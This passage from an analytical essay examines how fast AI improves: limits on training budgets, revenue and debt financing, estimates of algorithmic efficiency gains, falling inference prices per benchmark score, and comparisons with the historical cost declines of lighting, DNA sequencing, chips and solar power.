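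Carey started from about $10 million, the estimated cost of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development, so Carey took that as the most a company could spend on one experiment. The trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, the same share it spent at the peak of the Manhattan Project. That would let the trend last five to six years. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add another three to four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years without a drastic change in the economy, and might end sooner.

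In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. If AI had been using far more computing than people realised, each unit of computing had achieved less than they thought, and progress depended on growth that could not continue. Progress would then probably slow before long, with AI at a disappointing level. Garfinkel noted that in other fields, such as drug development, people usually treat rapidly rising research spending as a bad sign.

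The tenfold yearly growth ended before developers had reached Carey's ceilings. The largest training runs grew less than twofold between 2018 and early 2021, and GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, probably cost only $5 million to $12 million to train. Growth since then has been fast but well below the old trend, so the ceilings are further away than Carey calculated. If the cost of the largest run had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year from $10 million in 2018, it would reach $20 billion in 2027 and $200 billion in 2029.

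Carey's ceiling for companies also proved too low. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, though that covers experiments and serving customers as well as training. Investment in data centres, hardware and networks came to 1.4% of US output in the first quarter of 2026, a larger share than the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

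Garfinkel correctly predicted that growth in computing would slow but expected disappointing results, and METR's time horizon has instead grown faster since 2024 than before. Garfinkel did not account for models becoming useful enough to pay for much larger successors, but did accept that there might be good reasons to treat AI differently from other fields.

### Whether revenue can support larger budgets

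AI companies' revenue has lately grown faster than their spending on computing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. Better models attract customers, whose payments help buy more computing, which helps produce better models.

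Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share. You and Bye note that revenue growth may have slowed during 2026. They suggest that the surge may have come from coding agents becoming widely useful, much as revenue jumped after ChatGPT appeared and then grew more slowly. Further surges would depend on models passing similar thresholds, for example by automating office work outside programming.

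Current revenue is also small compared with investment. Generative AI as a whole brings in nearly $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye. Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Comparing these figures somewhat overstates the gap, because data centres last for several years and some serve other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements to show. But investors are clearly paying for expected growth as well as present sales.

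The largest builders can no longer cover that investment with the cash from their operations. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had been growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash grew 23%. It projected that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending began to overtake cash in the second quarter. The companies remain very profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its working life, but further growth at this pace would require them to borrow, issue shares or use up savings.

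Lenders have been willing to fund AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance computing for Anthropic, under a programme the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Two suppliers that benefit from the project, Broadcom and Google, agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Investors charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supported and 8.5% on a smaller part that it didn't. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing, but its evidence is strongest for a period of rapidly rising revenue and is a weaker guide to how lenders would behave if revenue disappointed.

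For now, the leading developers can also grow by taking a larger share of existing supply. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with 20% and grew fourfold each year while the world total tripled each year, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the total, and for them to keep growing fourfold a year, the world would have to more than double its AI investment every year.

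That investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing by 70% a year and the rest of the economy stood still, it would reach a tenth of world output in a little over four years, or in just over three if it doubled every year. Revenue can therefore postpone the budget limit by several years, but spending could keep growing this fast for long only if AI accelerated economic growth to an unprecedented degree.

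AI computing would keep growing even if spending reached its limit and stayed constant. For several years, companies would add new chips faster than they retired old ones, and each year's chips would provide more computing per dollar than the last. But at today's rate of improvement, the computing that a fixed yearly budget buys would double only every two to three years, while training compute now doubles every six months.

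## How quickly AI needs less computing for the same result

Even if their budgets stopped growing, developers could still make progress by finding methods that need less computing. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of this kind of progress. An analyst picks a level of performance, finds the least computing anyone had used to reach it by each date, and calculates how fast that minimum falls. The name is slightly misleading because most estimates also include reductions in computing that come from better training data.

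### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

OpenAI published an early estimate in 2020, based on AlexNet, a 2012 program that identifies objects in photographs. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less training compute. The compute required had halved every 16 months, which gives k = 0.52. Under Moore's law, computing would have become 11 times cheaper over the same period, so with both improvements a developer could have matched AlexNet for about a 480th of the original cost.

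OpenAI compared this with doubling times of 10 months for DNA sequencing, two years for transistor density and six years for solar energy. AI methods had improved faster than chips and solar panels but more slowly than sequencing.

Over shorter periods, OpenAI found much faster gains. Translation programs needed 61 times less computing after three years, and programs that play Go needed eight times less after one. OpenAI suggested that this is because a new ability usually takes a great deal of computing at first, and refined versions then take much less. A short record that starts with a breakthrough therefore tends to show a steep fall in computing needed.

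This measure doesn't count methods that make a task possible for the first time, because there is no earlier amount of computing to compare them with. Such methods may be worth more than any later reduction in computing. The measure also covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it.

### Estimates from published language models

Language models are harder to study because companies often don't disclose how much computing they use for training, and models quickly reach near-maximum scores on benchmarks. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a formula relating a model's error in predicting text to its size, training data and release date. The computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: about 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold drop each year.

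Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues used the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and a formula in which capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = a · ln(training compute) + b

Better methods raise b, while a measures how much capability extra computing adds. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year and a averaged 0.168, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year. But a is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share the same methods and differ mainly in size. The first two generations gave yearly factors of five and four, while the third gave 20. The factor is larger when a is small, because better methods then have to explain more of the progress. With statistical error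 included, the yearly factor ranged from 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports even faster gains. For each level of capability reached between 2023 and 2025, it fits a trend line to the models that set new lows for the computing needed to reach that level. The computing needed fell 16-fold a year on the median trend line and 60-fold on a weighted average. These figures measure how quickly others can catch up with a leading model, which is easier than reaching a new level. One shortcut is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's computing, even though the small model could not exist without the large one.

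Extrapolating from a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computing. If that rate continued for a year, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 244 million. Epoch AI's review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives this example. Its author, Anson Ho, who also worked on the 2024 estimate, now guesses that the computing needed falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

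The 2024 estimate, which used a statistical formula, assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Similar results from different sources are not much reassurance either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of about 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but argues that they measured different things.

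Progress may have sped up in 2026. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The trend doesn't hold training compute fixed, so it doesn't show a sevenfold rise in efficiency. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and extra computing in quick succession, which would make much of the jump delayed progress.

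### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training the same model with and without a particular improvement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with small language models and found that most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so a model with all the improvements achieved a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual savings together.

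The 2024 estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, so something else must account for most of it. Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation by varying the size of the training run. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Their results imply that the total gain between 2012 and 2023 depended heavily on scale. The middle row below comes from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026).

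| Operations in the training run | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Yearly factor | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 20 | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| 10¹⁸ | 155 | 1.6 | 0.46 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3,360 | 2.1 | 0.74 |

For the smallest training runs, methods improved more slowly than Moore's law. For the largest, the switch to transformers cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor of 352, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from cut it by another factor of 3.7. Both changes matter more in larger runs. All the smaller improvements together contributed a factor of only 2.6.

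The last row extrapolates from the LSTM experiments, which used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so it assumes the pattern holds for runs more than 100,000 times larger. The 2024 estimate is still 6.5 times higher. Better data, which the experiments did not test, may explain part of the gap.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Newer text alone made training 12 times more efficient, and newer methods alone made it 3.7 times more efficient. Using both made it about 15 times more efficient, or 1.57 times per year, well below the 44 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han think careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

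Gundlach is less convinced that data accounts for most of the gain. GPT-2, the 2019 model used as the starting point, was probably trained on the same text about ten times, so some of the apparent gain from better text may come from using more text and repeating it less. Gundlach also analysed a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, in which the training text stays the same. The results suggest a gain of about 1.6 times a year since 2019, although the contest's founder expects that some of the winning techniques won't work in larger models.

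### What this does to effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. This is simple to calculate if a new method saves the same proportion of computing in every run. Suppose instead that a method cuts the computing needed by a factor of two in a run of one unit, and that this factor doubles with every eightfold increase in the size of the run. A developer discovers the method in year 0, invents nothing afterwards, and uses four times as much computing each year as the year before.

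| Year | Training compute | Saving at that size | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 | 81 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 512 |

Over three years, training compute grows 64-fold and effective compute grows 256-fold. An analyst would attribute the remaining factor of four to algorithmic progress, at about 1.6-fold a year (k = 0.46), even though nobody had a new idea after year 0. In general, if the saving rises with training compute to the power p, and training compute grows at rate g, measured efficiency grows at rate p times g. Here p is one third and g is 1.39, which gives k = 0.46.

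The mistake leads to a wrong forecast when growth in computing changes. If the developer's computing stayed at 64 units in year 4, the analyst would expect effective compute to rise from 512 to about 810, but it would stay at 512. Small tests can have the opposite effect and make the new method look worse than it is. In a run using 1/64 of a unit, it would need twice as much computing as the old method, and the developer might abandon it.

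The result also depends on the method chosen for comparison. In the example, effective compute grows only 64-fold when measured against the new method, the same as training compute. Gundlach and colleagues find this problem in real models. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model processes each word. A series of ever larger models of this kind gains about 63% in efficiency each year compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always about twice as efficient as they are.

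The bias is smaller if developers compare each model with a recent one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could test the 2026 methods in a run of the 2025 size. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that result, the gain at constant scale would be 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over similarly short intervals. If so, scale inflates their figures only a little. Companies have not published the data that would confirm this.

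Even without this bias, effective compute is very uncertain. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves between 1.6-fold and 10-fold a year, effective compute grows between 6.4-fold and 40-fold a year. After three years, it would have grown about 260-fold at the low end and 64,000-fold at the high end.

The cost of training a model to a fixed standard is a fairer comparison with light or sequencing, since it reflects better methods and cheaper chips but not larger budgets. Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it for $672. The cost therefore fell by a factor of 64 to 74 in five years, or k of about 0.85, faster than sequencing's long-run average of 0.58. Gundlach attributes roughly a factor of ten to cheaper computing and a factor of three to needing fewer operations. The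 remaining factor of a little over two probably came from making better use of the chips, though errors in the early figures could account for it.

### Other kinds of algorithm

Programs outside AI have also become much more efficient, though the rate varies widely. Grace's 2013 study found that better algorithms often contributed nearly as much to progress as better hardware. Programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems improved by only 5 to 15% a year in competitions. Some programs for mixed integer programming, which businesses use for tasks such as scheduling, roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Grace cautioned that people had pointed to this field because its progress was so fast.

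A broader survey avoids some of that selection bias. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform how people could use them. For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43% of the families had improved at least as much as hardware.

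In the table, the ranges are those the sources give, and they don't all measure the same kind of uncertainty.

| Task | Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability problems | Grace | 1.05–1.15 times | | 0.05–0.14 |
| Mixed integer programming | Grace | 2 | | 0.69 |
| Image recognition | OpenAI | 1.7 | | 0.52 |
| Small language models | Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 0.45 |
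| Small language models, fixed text | Gundlach | 1.6 | | 0.48 |
| Language models at 2023 scale | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | | 0.74 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 | 1.04 |
| Most capable language models | Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | 1.8 |
| Language models, best guess | Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 | 2.3 |
| Catching up with earlier models | MIRI | 16–60 | | 2.8–4.1 |

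AI is in the fast-improving minority of algorithms, but the better-supported estimates range from about 1.6 to 2.8 times a year, which includes the rate for mixed integer programming. Gains of six times a year or more would be exceptional, but the estimates that high are the least certain, and the highest ones measure catching up.

Outside AI, too, the savings from a better algorithm normally depend on the size of the problem. A simple way to sort a list compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps for n items, while better methods take about n log₂ n. The better methods save a factor of about 100 on a list of a thousand items and 50,000 on a list of a million. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing items can do much better than n log₂ n, and programmers reached that limit in the 1940s. Nobody has established a comparable minimum for training a language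 model.

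## How fast the price of a fixed AI capability falls

The AI record most like those for past technologies is the price customers pay for a fixed level of performance. This is a price for inference, whereas algorithmic efficiency concerns the computing needed to train a model. An analyst can measure the price of reaching a given benchmark score with any model, much as Nordhaus measured the price of 1,000 lumen-hours of light from any lamp.

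### Following the cheapest model

The usual way to measure this decline is to choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that had reached it by each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). One was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science on which GPT-4 scored 33%.

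| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months. That is a 27-fold fall per year based on the first and last prices alone, or 40-fold per year based on Epoch's fitted line (k = 3.7). Most of the drop came in about ten weeks of 2024, when two small models lowered the price from $6 to $0.13. The capability was also modest, since guessing would score 25% on this test.

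Epoch found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The highest rate, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, is based on four models released within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, and would have had to keep falling at the same pace for another five months to reach the yearly figure.

Stanford HAI, which publishes the annual AI Index, reports a fall of more than 280-fold in the price of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The price went from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Stanford describes this period as about 18 months, which would mean a 43-fold fall per year. But the two models came out 22 months apart, so the price fell 21-fold per year (k = 3.1). Epoch's data includes the same models and prices, so Stanford's figure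 isn't independent evidence. Measured from March 2023, when GPT-3.5 Turbo cut the price to $2, the fall was only about 8-fold per year.

### Counting tokens as well as their price

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an answer when models use different numbers of tokens. Reasoning models use many tokens, so they can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. A newer model can also cost more per token but less for the same result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To solve about 27% of them, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. The total cost fell roughly threefold, even though GPT-5.2 cost nearly three times as much per token.

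Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying each model's price by the tokens it used. They studied April 2024 to November 2025 and concentrated on models that improved on earlier ones in score or price. The cost of achieving a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval ran from a 47% annual rise to a 32-fold annual fall. Within GPQA, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

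In a newer paper, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate a somewhat faster fall of 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year (k = 2.6), across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Coarser evidence suggests that prices have fallen at about the same overall rate since late 2021.

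### Prices across the whole market

Economists who study all the models on sale find that prices fall more slowly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the quality-adjusted price on OpenRouter drops by about 70% a year (k = 1.2). Developers rarely change the price of an existing model, so nearly all of the fall comes from new models that offer more for a similar price. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) tracks tiers of models instead of benchmark scores and finds that prices halve every 1.1 years in the economy tier (k = 0.63) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier (k = 0.45).

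*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest estimate of how fast quality-adjusted prices fall, applying the hedonic method to 21,024 posted prices. The price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (k = 0.51, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models.

Part of the gap between Zhu's estimate and Roodman and Bye's comes from the method. Zhu counts every listing, including models that few buyers would choose. The hedonic method also values capability by what sellers charge for it at the time. Average capability rose by about one and a half standard deviations, but a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost only about 75% more, so the method gave the improvement little weight. When Zhu weighted 56 models by how much customers used them in 2025, k rose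 from 1.9 to 3.1.

The cheapest model's price is the better comparison with lighting, because Nordhaus's price for 1992 assumed an efficient fluorescent lamp rather than the average household bulb. But in Zhu's data, even the price of the cheapest model above the January 2025 median capability fell at a rate of only 0.46. Differences in periods, scores and token counts must therefore explain much of the gap. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but the token counts for that test were measured only once, in mid-2026, and covered few of the cheapest models.

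### AI prices beside the historical records

| Record | Period | Yearly gain per dollar | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, fixed scores, price per token (Epoch AI) | 2021–2025 | 9–900 times | 2.2–6.8 |
| AI, GPT-3.5's score, price per token (Stanford HAI) | 2022–2024 | 21 | 3.1 |
| AI, fixed scores, cost of answers (Roodman and Bye) | Since 2023 | 13 | 2.6 |
| AI, fixed scores, cost of answers (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | 5–10 | 1.6–2.3 |
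| AI, whole marketplace (Zhang and colleagues) | 2024–2026 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| AI, all listed models (Zhu) | 2025–2026 | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| Genomes, fastest four years | 2007–2011 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Computations | 1980–2006 | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| Genomes, whole record | 2001–2022 | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| Solar capacity | 1976–2019 | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| Light | 1800–1992 | 1.04 | 0.042 |

Roodman and Bye calculate that AI has become cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century to 1973. The table's figures for AI and sequencing, 2.6 and 0.58, give a similar ratio.

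*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), which summarizes the full report, goes further and says AI's price is falling faster than any of the four "ever fell". That is true over periods of several years, since k averaged 1.7 in sequencing's best four years. It is not true of single years, because the cost of sequencing a genome fell 21-fold (k = 3.0) in the year after October 2007. AI's price has not fallen at a record rate by either of the two market-wide estimates.

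### Why the price falls

A lower price can come from cheaper chips, better methods, thinner profit margins or a seller's willingness to lose money. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the first three using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies compete to sell access to these models, so prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The table applies this reasoning to the paper's estimates. Where prices fall faster among all models than among open-weight ones, it attributes the difference to competition.

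| Cause | Yearly factor, GPQA Diamond | k | Yearly factor, AIME | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 1.17 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 0.14 | 2.5 | 0.91 |
| All three | 5.3 | 1.67 | 11.7 | 2.46 |

The hardware factor is the most certain. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 P100, a gain of about 1.5 times a year. Competition's share is much less certain, because the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap widely. Still, one plausible mechanism is that open models have cut profit margins throughout the industry, as the venture capital firm a16z claims.

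The factor for algorithms probably includes some savings that come from larger training budgets. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for example by distilling a large model into a small one or training a small model for unusually long. It cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can reduce the computing needed per answer about tenfold. Such methods help explain why the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU shrank from 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2022 to 3.8 billion in 2024.

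One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors let AI companies sell at a loss. A subsidy speeds up the yearly fall in prices only while the subsidy is growing. If a company went from charging twice its costs to charging half of them over three years, its prices would fall fourfold even with no technical progress. That gives k = 0.46, less than a fifth of Roodman and Bye's rate. Open-weight models provide a partial check, because companies that merely host them have less reason to sell at a loss. The cost of a fixed score on the best-value open-weight models still fell by a factor of 4.6 to 4.7 a year. Among all open-weight models, however, the cost of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold, and the uncertainty interval included a rise.

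### Whether a cheap model provides the same service

Two models with the same benchmark score may not be equally useful, whereas a lumen-hour of light is as useful from a cheap lamp as from an expensive one. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the rapid fall in price might be partly an artefact of measuring capability with benchmarks. It considers its own 2025 study unusually vulnerable to this problem.

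Zhu tested for a related fault and found that on six of the nine benchmarks linking older and newer models, models from different years scored differently even when their estimated capability was the same. This could happen if some models had been trained on the questions. Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models but reduced k from 0.51 to 0.34 on Zhu's main method, and from 0.89 to 0.38 on another. This supports Lewis's argument that tests can rank models in the same order but show different gaps between them.

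Some kinds of work have no price to track yet because no tested model does them well enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that tested six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the models, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Where AI can do the work, the model may be only part of the cost. Another reader of Roodman and Bye expected the full cost of dependable work, including retries and human checks, to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Suppose the AI for a task costs $1 and a person's time to check the result costs $5. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls by about 15%, from $6 to $5.08. Solar electricity reached a similar point when panels became cheap compared with land, labour and grid connections.

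### The rising cost of the best models

The price of a fixed score can fall while the best available model becomes more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on their three benchmarks, because the best models were larger and used more tokens. These rates are rough because each sample contains only five to seven record-setting models. They cite an extreme case in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI.

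The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that these costs will be a lasting burden, because reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which customers pay for every time. Epoch AI replies that the burden is temporary for any particular task. If a job cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the price to $500 in two years.

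Both points can be true, and together they determine what a customer with a fixed budget gets. Suppose the best model costs $1 per task today, each year's new best model costs ten times as much as the last, and the price of any given ability falls tenfold a year. Next year's best model will cost $10 at release and $1 a year later. The following year's will cost $100 at release and $1 two years later, in year 4. A customer with $1 per task will by then be two years behind the frontier, having seen progress at half its speed. In general, if frontier costs rise at a rate r and the price of a fixed ability falls at a rate f, progress on a fixed budget runs at f / (f + r) of the frontier's speed.

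Gundlach and colleagues found a similar effect on GPQA Diamond, where scores improved about half as fast with cost held constant. The effect was much smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, where record scores rose 14% and 12% faster than cost-adjusted scores.

Customers may also respond to lower prices by using far more AI. In an example from IMD (2026), a business school, the price of a unit of AI work falls from $1 to 10 cents, but a job that needed one unit now needs 50, so the bill rises to $5. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months after a coding agent spread among its engineers.

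### Three years compared with two centuries

If the price of a fixed AI capability kept falling 13-fold a year, it would take a little over three years to match the roughly 3,500-fold fall in the price of light between 1800 and 1992. But Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows, from a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given level of capability to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. The 13-fold average therefore depends on how many of the capability levels in the data are new.

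Nordhaus tracked the price of one unchanging service for 192 years. The AI equivalent would be tracking the price of GPT-4-level answers for decades, and the closest available figure is the rate of price decline for two-year-old capabilities. That rate is k = 1.5, still more than twice the long-run average for sequencing but slightly below the rate in sequencing's best four years.

Short records are also sensitive to their first and last months. In Zhu's index, February and September 2025 account for half of the total decline, and prices did not fall between January and July 2026. Starting a month later lowers k from 0.51 to 0.43, and ending a month later raises it to 0.73, although a change of data source that month may explain the increase. The price of light also fell in steps, but Nordhaus's record spans several kinds of lamp and includes decades in which filament bulbs barely improved,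 while the AI record covers a single investment boom.

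## Whether young technologies usually improve this fast

AI's price record covers about five years, while Nordhaus's record for light covers almost two centuries. Comparing their averages therefore means comparing AI's early years with most of the history of artificial lighting. If technologies usually improve fastest when they are new, AI's pace might be normal for its age, and it would be fairer to compare it with the early years of lamps, aircraft and chips.

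### Why a young technology might improve faster

Wright's law gives one reason. Suppose a factory makes the same number of units every year. Its cumulative production is then proportional to its age t, so cost falls in proportion to t^(−w), and the improvement rate at any age is

k = w / t

With the typical learning rate of 20% (w = 0.32), cost falls at a rate of 0.16 per year in year two and 0.016 per year in year twenty. The average rate between the first year and the hundredth is 0.015 per year. Early progress is fast because the second year's output doubles the factory's experience, while the hundredth year's output adds 1%.

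This effect is much too small to explain AI's speed. A product with that learning rate would match METR's original trend (k = 1.19) only when it was about three months old. The effect also fades quickly if production is growing. When yearly output grows at a rate g, the formula becomes

k = w · g / (1 − exp(−gt))

The world's AI computing capacity has grown at a continuous rate of about 1.19 per year. With that value for g, a one-year-old technology improves 44% faster than it eventually will, but a three-year-old technology improves only 3% faster.

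A second reason is that the parts of a product get cheaper at different rates. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes this for electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. As the fast-improving parts get cheaper, the slower ones make up more of the total cost. Suppose half of a product's cost is in parts that get 30% cheaper with each doubling of production, and half is in parts that get 5% cheaper. The first doubling cuts the total cost by 17.5%, but the eleventh cuts it by only about 6%.

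However, costs can fall slowly at first. The same review cites evidence from coal power plants that learning follows a different pattern early on, which would give an S-shaped curve.

### Early rates of past technologies

| Measure | Early period | k | Later period | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | 1959–1975 | 0.69 | 1971–2024 (transistors) | 0.35 |
| Aircraft speed record | 1903–1913 | 0.15 | 1913–1934 | 0.06 |
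| Genomes per dollar, after new machines arrived | 2007–2011 | 1.7 | 2011–2022 | 0.25 |
| Solar capacity per dollar | 1956–1976 | 0.15 | 1976–2019 | 0.13 |
| Computations per dollar | 1945–1980 | 0.37 | 1980–2006 | 0.64 |

Chips, aircraft and sequencing fit the idea that technologies improve fastest when they are new. Filament bulbs do too, since they made most of their efficiency gains before 1920. Solar panels barely fit it. Farmer and Lafond put the price of a watt of solar capacity in 1956 at about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, which implies that the price fell only slightly faster in the first two decades than it did later. Electronic computing contradicts the idea, because its price fell faster after 1980 than before.

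Rockets and lasers also improved quickly, but their records don't show a slowdown with age. Figures in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979) imply a rate of 0.22 for the greatest height reached by liquid-fuelled rockets between 1926 and 1957. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the intensity of the brightest artificial light rose by about half a per cent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year (k = 0.64) for 65 years, mostly because of lasers.

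The early periods in the table range from four to 35 years, so the next table compares AI with the fast early phases of other technologies over periods of similar length.

| Measure | Period | k |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, original trend | Six years from 2019 | 1.19 |
| Genomes per dollar | Six years from October 2007 | About 1.2 |
| Components per chip | Six years from 1959 | 0.69 |
| Aircraft speed record | Six years from 1907 | 0.23 |
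| METR's time horizon, recent trend | Since 2024 | 2.3 |
| Genomes per dollar | Two to three years from October 2007 | 1.9–2.1 |

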